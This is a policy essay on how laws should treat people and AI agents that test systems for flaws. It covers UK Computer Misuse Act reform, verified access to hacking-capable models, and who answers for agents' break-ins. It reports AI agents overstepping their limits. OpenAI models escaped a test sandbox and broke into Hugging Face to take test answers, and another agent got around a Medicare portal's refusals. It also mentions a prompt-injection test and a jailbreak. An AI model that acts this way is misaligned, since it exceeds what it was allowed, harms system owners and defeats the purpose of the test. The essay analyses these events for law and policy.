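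A rule based only on conduct has trouble with unfinished cases. If police arrest a tester and a thief an hour after each has read a stranger's message, the tester has not yet reported the flaw and the thief has not yet sold the message. The thief could say that he was about to file a report. Only evidence of purpose separates them, such as a test plan, a half-written report, a question to a supervisor the day before, or an advertisement offering stolen mail for sale. Purpose also matters when a careful test goes wrong. If the student's email spread from a test mailbox to 50 real ones, her conduct would look like an attack, but her notes on how she tried to contain it would show that she had not meant one.

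Much of this evidence is still conduct, but from before or around the time of the test. Criminal courts often infer intention this way. To decide whether a man who took a coat from a restaurant meant to steal it, they ask whether it resembled his own and whether he returned it. Courts can judge purpose only from outward acts, but they will make fewer mistakes if they consider acts from before the test as well as after it.

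AI testing leaves better traces than many other activities, because a company that runs a chatbot often keeps records of prompts and a researcher can keep her own. Twenty small variations of a prompt sent to a test mailbox, ending soon after the first leak, look like an experiment, while a single successful prompt sent to hundreds of strangers looks like theft. Such records are not conclusive, because a criminal also has to experiment before he attacks, and his first 20 prompts may look like the researcher's.

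### Who should have to prove good faith

Child gave his evidence on 3 February 2026 to a House of Commons committee examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security duties for essential services. He argued that changes to the Computer Misuse Act should accompany the bill.

Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, asked Child why the law should change when prosecutors would surely never consider it in the public interest to charge someone for helpful work. Child agreed that excessive prosecution was not the problem. He argued that the offence itself does harm, because companies either avoid useful work or do it knowing that it may be criminal. The legal risk makes it harder for them to get insurance, adopt professional standards and report accurately what they have done. Some of the work also goes to companies in countries with more permissive laws, such as the United States and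 Israel.

The evidence for this chilling effect is suggestive. In a 2023 CyberUp survey, 71% of threat intelligence researchers, who study attackers and their methods, worried about breaching the Act by accident. Two-thirds of respondents to a Home Office request for evidence thought the Act gave legitimate security work too little protection. But people with a grievance are more likely to answer such requests, and researchers who worry about a law may still run their tests. When another MP asked whether permissive countries had more security workers and better protection, Child said he understood they did, but he relied on the industry's own modelling.

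He proposed a defence with a reversed burden of proof. The prosecution would still have to prove that the defendant accessed the system without authorisation, but the defendant would then have to show that her conduct met an objective standard of public interest. A sincere belief that she was helping would not be enough. In English law, a defendant with this kind of burden normally has to show that her account is more likely true than not, a lower standard than beyond reasonable doubt.

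Ministers have worried that criminals would abuse such a defence. In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected amendments to the Act because they could create a loophole for cyber criminals, according to Computer Weekly. Vallance had himself recommended a public interest defence in a review he wrote as the government's chief scientific adviser. By December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, was saying that the government was looking at a defence for researchers who met certain safeguards.

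Child told the committee that the idea of hostile hackers proving they had acted in the public interest was "almost ridiculous". He added that honest researchers who felt free to share what they knew would help the authorities catch more criminals. This is convincing for ordinary thieves. A man who read 200 strangers' messages and told nobody has no evidence that he acted in the public interest, so he would be no better off than he is today.

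The answer is less convincing for people who sincerely believe they are fighting crime. A security company might break into a server to recover a client's stolen files and damage the server, which could belong to a hospital that the thieves had also hacked. CyberUp's draft would let the company argue that its actions were necessary to prevent crime. The defence would cover acts that impair a computer, under section 3 of the Act, as well as simple access. Portugal avoids much of this risk by excluding anyone who disrupts a system or alters data. A British defence could do the same without hindering people who only look for flaws.

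Reversing the burden of proof can also hurt honest testers. A security company can produce a contract, a written plan and logs, but the student may have only a few screenshots and a friend who remembers her mentioning the test. She could be telling the truth and still fail to show that her account is more likely than not. A compromise would require her only to produce some evidence of good faith, and the prosecution would then have to disprove her good faith. This would protect her better, but it would also give a thief with a plausible story a better chance of acquittal.

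Even if a tester's defence eventually succeeds, police may take her computer and phone months before a court hears it, and she may lose her job in the meantime. The Maltese students were charged more than two years after sending their email. A statutory defence could have led to an acquittal, but only the police or prosecutors could have spared them the wait. A charging policy and a statutory defence therefore work best together, because the policy can stop a bad case early and the defence helps a tester when the prosecutor disagrees with her.

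### Reports as evidence, confession and cover

A quick report of a flaw is the best evidence of good faith most testers will have, because it is dated, the recipient can check it, and it makes the flaw less useful to the finder. Suppose a company's logs show that its AI assistant leaked one message at 2 p.m., and a student's report of the leak arrived at 5 p.m. A thief who wanted to keep reading mail would have had no reason to send that report.

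The time between the first access and the report matters more than the report itself. A thief might read strangers' mail for three weeks, notice that the company has begun to investigate and send in a polite report the next morning. He would look like a researcher to anyone who hadn't checked the server logs for his earlier access. He might also report one flaw promptly as cover while he exploits another or keeps copies of the messages. A good-faith rule should therefore treat a report as strong evidence only after someone has checked it against records that the reporter does not control.

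A strict reporting deadline can also count against a careful tester. The student found the flaw in one assistant and then checked two others. If she waited a week to finish testing, a prosecutor could argue that she had not reported immediately. She can avoid that risk by reporting to the first company before she tests the second assistant, but this takes more work, and one company may fix the flaw while the others don't know about it.

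Reporting a flaw can also incriminate the tester, because the details engineers need to reproduce it are much the same facts a prosecutor would have to prove. Child told MPs that an industry could not be told its work was both vital and criminal and then be asked to document it "in an itemised fashion". He thought basic security practices had to be legalised before companies could report honestly to the authorities.

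Portugal's exemption does not remove this risk. To qualify, a tester must send her report to a government body. If she turns out to have copied two more messages than necessary, she has already given the state a dated account of conduct that the exemption may not cover. A cautious tester therefore has a reason to leave out the details engineers need most, or to report nothing.

Lawmakers could reduce that risk by barring prosecutors from using a report as evidence against the person who filed it, while still letting them use the company's logs and anything else they found independently. The thief who reported late would gain little, because prosecutors could still use the logs of his three weeks of reading. The student could describe her test in full, including the mistake with the classmate's mailbox. The protection would have to exclude false reports and threats, because otherwise an extortionist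 could put his demand in a report and keep it out of court.

Filing anonymously would protect the student in another way, because nobody could easily use the report against her, but she could not easily use it to defend herself either. If the company traced the test to her account, she would have to prove that she wrote the unsigned report. Anonymous reporting, which few systems allow, therefore suits people who expect never to be identified better than people who fear they will be.

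A database could offer both protections by recording the date of an anonymous report and giving its author a secret code. If police questioned the student six months later, she could use the code to show that she had sent the report and when. Otherwise, her name would stay out of the record. Someone might still identify her from her internet connection or writing style, and a court could order the operator to hand over whatever it had kept, though that would be much less if the operator had never collected her name.

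## Status: protecting only accredited or verified testers

A law or a company can also use a status criterion, which protects testers based on their qualifications, employer, job or nationality rather than what they did. Two people could then run the same test and only one would be protected from punishment.

Most systems that use status add other conditions. A surgeon needs both a licence and the patient's consent to operate. The British government's plan to change its hacking law would combine accreditation with strict limits on what a tester may do. AI companies use status to decide who may use their most capable models for security work. Approval gives a tester better tools but no permission to enter anyone else's system.

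### The Computer Misuse Act 1990

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 grew out of a case that resembles the student's. In the mid-1980s Robert Schifreen and Steve Gold got into the Duke of Edinburgh's message box on Prestel, BT's online information service, after Schifreen noticed a simple username and password at a trade show. Prosecutors charged them under a forgery law, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld their acquittal because that law did not cover what they had done.

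Raywood's *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums* explains that a person commits an offence under section 1 of the Act if they make a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. A court has convicted at least one security practitioner, Daniel Cuthbert, under the Act. NCC Group, a security company, told Raywood that section 1 also hampers the study of criminals' computers, because researchers will not ask criminals for permission.

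Campaigners had been pressing for reform of the Computer Misuse Act since January 2020, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. A Conservative home secretary promised to explore reform in 2021, but a 2023 consultation disappointed campaigners. Labour proposed a public interest defence in opposition, rejected similar amendments once in government, and came to support the idea of a defence in December 2025.

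In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told a committee of MPs that the government was developing a "limited defence" to section 1. According to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), he said the Home Office was reviewing comments from a meeting with more than 75 people from security organisations. The MPs were debating a Conservative amendment that would have made ministers review the case for a defence. The amendment described ethical research by its aim and by how researchers handled their findings, which they had to keep secure and share only with people responsible for the system's security. It set no condition on who the researchers were. The committee dropped the amendment after Narayan's assurances.

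In May 2026, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme for a session of Parliament, promised reform in a National Security Bill aimed mainly at hostile states. The bill would also create Cyber Crime Risk Orders to control the behaviour of cyber criminals.

### What the government proposed

The speech did not say who would get the defence. A week later, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported four conditions, citing people who had attended government briefings.

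| Reported condition | What it would leave out |
|---|---|
| The tester only scans systems that face the internet | Any test that enters a system or makes a model misbehave |
| She stops as soon as she identifies a vulnerability | Confirming that it is real and measuring how serious it is |
| She carries out the test herself | Work that she gives to junior staff or automated tools |
| She is a British national with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council | Everyone else |

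Scanning means sending requests to many computers and noting which programs respond and, often, which versions they run. Commercial services such as Shodan and Censys already do this continuously from outside Britain.

Only the council can give security professionals chartered status, similar to that of a chartered accountant. Officials told The Record's sources that about 300 people held the accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 people in the sector. The defence could cover even fewer, since some of the 300 may not be British.

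These details come from unnamed sources, and the government had published no draft. The Home Office did not address the four conditions in its reply. It said the bill would "balance supporting legitimate research with protecting national security" and that officials would keep working with the industry "as we refine our proposal".

The proposal may therefore have changed, but no new version is public. Morning Star's *Corbyn warns of new Labour threat to freedoms* reported in June that ministers had begun rushing a National Security (State Threats) Bill through Parliament. In late July, however, CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* still described the bill that would carry the reform as forthcoming. The government does not appear to have published the wording of a defence since then.

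### Why limit protection to so few people?

The Record reports that the government still worries, as Vallance did in 2025, about giving malicious hackers legal cover. In a March 2026 debate on an amendment proposing another defence, a member of the House of Lords warned against a "perverse incentive" that would let people with "malevolent intent" escape punishment (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The Conservative front bench supported the amendment's intentions.

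Status is easier to use than purpose or conduct when police must decide early. A scan is often the first step of an attack, and an honest scan looks the same as a hostile one. At that stage neither person has reported a flaw or stolen anything, so checking a name against a register gives an investigator useful information. A false claim to be on the register is also much easier to expose than a false claim about motives.

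Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, might have benefited from such a register. Computer Weekly reports that police came to his door after someone wrongly connected his research with the 2017 WannaCry attacks. With a register, the officers could have confirmed his profession in minutes, but they would still have had to examine his research to see whether it had anything to do with WannaCry.

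The reported plan's limits on conduct weaken the case for also requiring a high level of accreditation, because they rule out almost everything that would call for it. Someone who only scans, stops at the first vulnerability and reports it does little that could hurt anyone, whatever her qualifications. Accreditation would add more protection if the law allowed riskier tests, such as entering a criminal's server, where an unskilled tester could do damage.

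The accreditation rule would also probably stop few attackers. An attacker can use a commercial scanning service to find British servers that run faulty software, or scan from abroad, where British police would struggle to reach him. Lacking a legal defence would also deter few criminals from scanning.

### The critics' case

Critics told The Record that the accreditation rule was a "pay to play" model. It could exclude bug bounty hunters, academics, hobbyists and staff of smaller firms, who account for a significant share of the vulnerabilities disclosed worldwide. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, praised officials for talking to researchers but said the researchers had hoped for much more. She argued that a rule based on a person's job or certificate would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

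Many testers learn the work before anyone pays them for it, and a rule that protects only the fully qualified also leaves them unprotected while they gain the experience that qualification requires. CyberUp's competence principle is less strict, because a court would weigh it together with the other three principles.

The duty to stop at once would make reports less useful, because owners routinely ask for proof before they act and an accredited tester could not lawfully collect it. This matters most for flaws nobody has described before, which she could report only as suspicions. If she finds a server that runs a version of ChromaDB with the known bug, she can tell the owner the version number, and the owner can check the rest.

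A tester often learns that a language model has a flaw only by triggering it. Suppose the law allowed such tests but still required testers to stop once an attack succeeded. If an accredited tester's hidden instructions first worked on her third attempt, she would have to stop there. An engineer reading her report could not tell whether the attack works a third of the time or far less often, since an attack that works 5% of the time has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

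The in-person rule would disrupt ordinary commercial testing, where a senior tester supervises juniors and automated tools. The reported plan also does not specify whether a scan by an AI agent would count as the tester's own.

Some of The Record's sources thought the reforms mainly served the government's needs, because officials had said in meetings that the Act constrained the police and the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre replied that its activities comply with the law, and declined to say how many of its staff hold chartered status. This is thin evidence about the government's motives, but a defence for 300 chartered people would not help the centre much if few of its staff were among them.

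The industry also argues that firms in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States work under looser laws, and that none of these countries has reported trouble prosecuting cyber criminals as a result. The comparison is inexact because some of these countries rely on prosecutors to show restraint, which Britain could do without changing the Act.

Restraint of this kind already exists in Britain, and it favours people with connections. One researcher, whose company works with the police, told a senior officer about accessing a criminal's network. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would take the public interest into account. A hobbyist who had done the same would probably not know a senior officer to ask. Companies say they cannot instruct staff based on such a conversation.

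### The same scan by different people

The table shows how accreditation would change the outcome for people who all scan the internet for servers running the faulty versions of ChromaDB. The middle column applies the conditions that The Record reported. The last column applies the simpler rule, which depends only on conduct, including reporting promptly, whatever the person's purpose.

| Who scans, and what happens next | Reported British plan | Rule based on conduct |
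|---|---|---|
| An accredited British consultant tells the owners | Protected | Protected |
| The student tells the owners | Not protected | Protected |
| A French academic working in London tells the owners | Not protected | Protected |
| The accredited consultant has a trainee run the scan, then tells the owners | Probably not protected | Protected |
| The accredited consultant sells the list of servers to a gang | Unclear for the scan itself | Not protected |

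In the last case, accreditation gives the consultant a respectable explanation until someone discovers the sale. The government could close this gap by requiring testers to report flaws promptly to the owner, and may intend to. Other laws might also cover the sale. But people do abuse trusted positions, as Van Buren and a HackerOne employee did.

Accreditation would be more useful as a quick way to show good faith than as a requirement for protection. Police could check the register and drop baseless complaints against accredited testers early, while other testers could still show good faith through their conduct. However, investigators might come to treat a missing name as suspicious, which would leave hobbyists little better off than under the reported plan.

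The accreditation rule would also affect flaw databases, since they receive reports only from people who feel safe filing them. If the law protected only 300 people, unaccredited testers in Britain would still have reason to stay silent or report anonymously. Some British firms already do sensitive research through countries with clearer laws, according to industry bodies, but independent testers cannot easily do that.

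### Verified access to powerful models

AI companies began to sort testers by status because their models became good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A model that helps an engineer find a bug in a bank's software can help a thief find the same bug, and the company often cannot tell from the request who is asking. Some developers reduce a model's hacking abilities for everybody. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead kept those abilities and given fuller access to approved people and organisations.

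In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a preview of Claude Mythos, then the company's most advanced model, to a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). The group could use the model for defensive security work and was to share what it learned. Anthropic kept the model from the general public because it feared large-scale AI-enabled attacks.

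Anthropic soon invited about 150 more organisations in at least 15 countries, including power, water and telecom companies and healthcare providers. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that each would first have to meet the company's security requirements. These requirements protect the model from theft or misuse inside a member organisation, but meeting them does not show that every employee who uses the model is honest.

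On 6 October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives "qualifying security professionals" its most capable models with fewer automatic blocks on security work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), security teams apply for one of three levels of access, and Glasswing's members move to a level called Specialized Access. Teams that Anthropic would not have invited can therefore apply, but they still have to qualify.

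OpenAI introduced a similar programme, Daybreak, in May and divided it into two tiers in August. *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency WAM, describes what each tier allows.

| Programme | Who gets access | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Organisations that Anthropic selected, about 200 by June 2026 | Mythos models for defensive work |
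| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, as expanded in October 2026 | Security professionals who apply and qualify | Three levels of access with fewer automatic blocks |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Approved participants | General-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Approved participants | Models trained for security testing, vulnerability research and proving that an attack works |

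A British professional with access to OpenAI's Daybreak Red could still be prosecuted for using it on a stranger's server. The model can prove that a vulnerability is real, but the reported British defence would require her to stop before doing so. To prove it, she would still need the owner's permission. Verified access is therefore more useful to people who defend their own or a client's systems than to people who look for flaws in other people's products.

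OpenAI's later spending followed the same pattern. In September it committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support to people who protect essential services (OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). The programme started with American operators such as water utilities, electricity companies, local governments, community banks and nonprofits, with partner countries to follow, according to CNA's *OpenAI commits $1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. The subsidy partly addresses the "pay to play" complaint, since a small water company can get tools it could not otherwise afford. It does less for an outsider who notices a flaw in that company's software.

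### When status means nationality

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026), both products used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards that limited its help with hacking. Mythos 5 was for approved users and had some of those safeguards lifted.

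Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reported that the government knew of a jailbreak that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said the demonstration exposed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company had a commercial reason to play the problem down. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence and no detailed explanation, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

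The episode shows how much verified access depends on the public model's safeguards. If anyone with a public account could jailbreak Fable 5 into behaving like Mythos 5, the list of approved organisations would no longer limit who could use Mythos 5's capabilities. Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a method that defeated all its safeguards, though it accepted that narrower attacks were possible.

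Nationality proved an impractical test for access. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not reliably identify foreign users. This cut off American defenders too. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reported that the company called the order disproportionate. By October Anthropic was offering approved users a newer version, Mythos 5.1.

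Nationality is also a poor guide to what a person will do with a model or a flaw. A Canadian engineer on Anthropic's own staff lost access under the American order, and the British defence would not cover a French academic in London. Governments that fear foreign spies have a reason to consider citizenship, since a person's home state may pressure her. But a foreign intelligence service can recruit a citizen, and an order that excludes every foreigner excludes many of the people who report flaws.

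### What status would mean for the student

Suppose the student lives in Britain and has sent her email to her classmate's mailbox without asking. Section 1 seems to apply, because she used a computer to get at data she knew she had no permission to read. The reported defence would not help her, because she has no accreditation. Even a chartered professional who sent the same email could not use the defence, because the email was not a scan.

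The student's status would matter if Parliament allowed a wider range of tests but kept the accreditation rule. The professional could then test and report all three assistants, while the student, with the same email and the same care, would have to hand her idea to someone accredited, who would have to repeat the work personally. She might find a willing lecturer at her university, but a finder without such contacts might give up.

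Verified access is a smaller obstacle. The student found the flaw by hand, but she might want a powerful model to write 50 variations of the hidden text so that the companies could check whether a fix stops them all. A public model's filters might block that request, because a thief would make the same one. She is unlikely to qualify as a security professional on her own, but her university's security team might apply and let her work under its supervision, much as Longpre and colleagues proposed for access to models in general.

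A tester without a sponsor can download an open-weight model and run it on her own computer. A thief can do the same, so requiring verification slows both down without stopping either. The tester would also have to keep her own record of her prompts as evidence of good faith, because the company would not have one.

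## When an AI agent does the testing

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Permission, good faith and status all describe people, so they are hard to apply to the steps an agent chooses after a tester gives it a task.

Suppose the student tells an agent to try 50 versions of the hidden text on a mailbox she opened for the test. The agent might do only that, or it might also find her classmate's address in her contacts and send the email there. Suppose instead that she isn't testing anything. She asks how much her university spends on its library, and the agent gets past a login page to read the accounts.

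| Case | Did she have permission? | Does good faith apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays within the scope she set | The same as if she had sent the emails herself | Yes, and her purpose and plan decide it |
| The agent exceeds that scope | Not for the classmate's mailbox | Perhaps, if she took enough care to limit the agent |
| Nobody intended a test | Not for the accounts | No, since nobody was looking for flaws |

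The first case is close to testing by hand. The student chose the target and wanted to find a flaw, so it matters little whether she or the agent typed the messages. The reported British rule that testers must do the work themselves might still exclude her. Versions of the other two cases happened to OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### An agent that left its test environment

In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know which model powered the agent and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

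Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models worked in an isolated environment where they could install software packages but could not otherwise use the internet. They found a way out, broke into Hugging Face and took the answers to the test. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

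OpenAI had intended a test and set a scope, as the student did in the second case, but the break-in was not good-faith research on Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI was trying to find and fix flaws there and the models broke in to cheat. OpenAI's better argument is that nobody intended the access. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove the offence, and OpenAI would not need to show good faith. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

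Checking the tester's status would not have prevented this. An accreditation scheme would presumably have approved OpenAI's staff, since OpenAI itself decides which security professionals may use its strongest hacking models, but their expertise did not keep the models inside the environment.

### An agent that was looking for statistics

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the research was part of an internal test of the agent. Nobody had asked the agent to test the portal.

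The Medicare web portal refused some of the OpenAI agent's requests, and the agent found a way around them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

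A person who carried on after those refusals would have known she lacked permission, and that knowledge is part of the offence under laws such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act. Here the agent received the refusals, and OpenAI's staff seem to have learned of them only weeks later, so a court would probably find that no person knew at the time.

A thief could try to exploit this gap by asking an agent for a neighbour's medical history and deliberately not watching how it gets the answer. His request would reveal his intent, because an agent has no lawful way to get the neighbour's records. A request for public spending figures wouldn't raise the same suspicion, because those are usually available to anyone. Developers could narrow the gap by making agents stop and ask a person whenever a system denies them access. Whoever approved the next step would then know about the denial, and a court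 could examine anyone's decision to turn off this safeguard.

Australia's federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Maltese students, who acted deliberately but reported what they found, did face charges. The two countries' laws differ, but a rule based on intention can put a careful human tester at greater legal risk than a company whose agent broke in by accident.

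### Who reports, and where

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
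| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw |

The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI's email. Albanese announced the breach a few days later.

OpenAI's email reported a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. That would have been the right channel for the student, but OpenAI was also reporting a break-in by its own agent, so Services Australia needed to respond to an incident as well as repair a flaw.

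An event like this one produces up to three kinds of report. The first covers the flaw in the portal. Services Australia needed that report immediately, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC could pass it on if other organisations ran the same software. The second covers the break-in, which the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page now lists as incident 1707. The third covers the agent's tendency to work around refusals, which other AI developers would want to know about because their agents may do the same. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* reported that Anthropic, Google and Meta had also disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems.

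The draft rules for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) fit this last kind of report best of the systems described so far, because they cover such break-ins regardless of intent. A member that recorded such a breach on 12 August would have had to file a report by 18 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

OpenAI did not know about the breach during the first weeks, so no reporting deadline would have helped then. Of the 83 days between the break-in and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach and at least 29 afterwards. Shortening the first period requires monitoring what agents do. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents using its models, and had notified more than 100 organisations.

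Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had waited to understand the facts first. He said it had learned that telling people early is better, even with partial information. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. A country that relies on such reports therefore has to avoid giving companies a reason to stay silent.

At the time, OpenAI could decide whether to tell the government. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. The article also said the United States has no general requirement that companies disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it.

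In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of them. The review recommended that the government consider requiring people to report "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" within a time limit. It also recommended exploring protection for AI developers and others who promptly report incidents and near misses, modelled on existing rules that limit how agencies may use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. If "others" includes independent testers, the student could report that her agent had strayed into her classmate's mailbox with less fear that her report would be used against her. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and has not published the review's findings.

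### Ten state bills and the effect on researchers

In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten bills from seven US states on the most powerful AI models. Four had become law by August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills generally require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report incidents.

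The ten bills create no duties, offences or liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbour for good-faith, authorised research that uses a powerful model. Disclose.io fears the bills could affect researchers indirectly, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse a request that might come from an attacker. Most of the bills give the developer no reason to check whether the user has permission.

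The wording of the bills matters most for agents. Michigan's bill covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", whether the user is an attacker or a hired tester. California's law and several others cover attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That wording excludes a test that a person directs, but it might include an agent scanning a client's network overnight with the client's permission. Connecticut avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as unauthorised access, or access beyond what was authorised, that damages the integrity or availability of data or systems. Disclose.io recommends that definition to other states, but notes that it still lets developers treat an authorised test as misuse.

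The high thresholds for harm are a strong reply to this fear. Michigan's bill concerns events that kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and California's threshold is more than 50 people or the same sum. No ordinary security test comes close to causing that much harm. Disclose.io accepts this reading but argues that a developer complies by restricting any ability that could in theory lead to such a disaster, long before anyone reaches the threshold.

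Disclose.io labels this prediction about how companies will behave as an inference. AI companies already refused many hacking requests before the bills existed, so the laws may change little. Someone could measure the effect by sending the same security requests to models released before and after a law took effect, though newer models may refuse more or less for other reasons.

Overly cautious filters hinder researchers and defenders. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models. The providers' filters blocked the work because it required submitting real attack commands, and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI's models had carried out the intrusion with some of their safeguards reduced. This does not show that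 state laws made the filters stricter, but it suggests what researchers and defenders would lose if filters became stricter.

A filter that checked for permission would help professionals most, because they can show a client's contract. The student has permission to test her own mailbox because she owns it, but ownership is harder for a company's software to verify.

### Who should answer for what an agent does

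Lawmakers could hold the user responsible for the agent's actions, hold the developer responsible, or protect testers who set limits, keep logs and report promptly. The table shows how each rule would apply to the student.

| Rule | The agent stays within scope | It reaches the classmate's mailbox | It reads the library accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user answers | She is safe | She is responsible | She is responsible |
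| The developer answers | Nobody has done wrong | The developer, if it failed to take reasonable steps | The developer, if it failed to take reasonable steps |
| Limits, logs and prompt reporting | She is safe | She is safe if her limits were sound and she reported at once | She is safe if she had taken ordinary care and reported at once |

Making the user responsible is simple, and US courts have begun to move that way. The Ninth Circuit, for example, treated Perplexity's assistant as the customer's tool. The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes a California rule, in effect since January, that bars defendants in civil lawsuits who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule stops people from blaming a machine that cannot pay compensation, but it does not divide the blame between a user and a developer. The events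 at Hugging Face and Medicare don't show how to divide it, because OpenAI was both user and developer.

In the case of the library accounts, it would be harsh to convict a user who asked an ordinary question and could not have predicted the break-in. The developer is better placed to prevent such break-ins because it can retrain the model and look for the same behaviour across many users. Australia's review suggested a criminal offence that would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that ...". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the heads of AI companies to be criminally liable because fines barely affect such rich companies.

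However, the developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use their copies, and a user may deliberately use an agent to attack someone. The risk of prosecution would also give developers a much stronger reason to refuse security work than the ten state bills do, so a law creating such an offence should state clearly that helping with an authorised test is not a failure to prevent harm.

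The rule based on limits, logs and reporting is the most useful for testers because a court can check each part. The student could give the agent a new account with no contacts, let it write only to her test mailbox, watch it work and keep a full log. If it still reached her classmate, she would stop it and tell both the classmate and the company that day. Telling the agent to leave other people alone is a much weaker limit because it works only if the agent obeys.

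Even strong limits can fail, as OpenAI's isolated environment did. The rule should therefore require limits suited to the agent's known abilities. Since July 2026, a company that tests hacking agents has had good reason to expect them to look for a way out. Although OpenAI had logs, it would have had trouble meeting the reporting condition for the Medicare breach because it waited at least 29 days after recording the incident to tell the agency.

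A thief could give an agent loose limits on purpose and call the break-in an accident. To be protected, he would have to report the break-in promptly and hand over a log of what the agent took, which would leave him little to gain from the theft. The rule should protect only against punishment. If the agent deleted the classmate's mail, the classmate should be able to claim compensation, even from a student who had done everything right.
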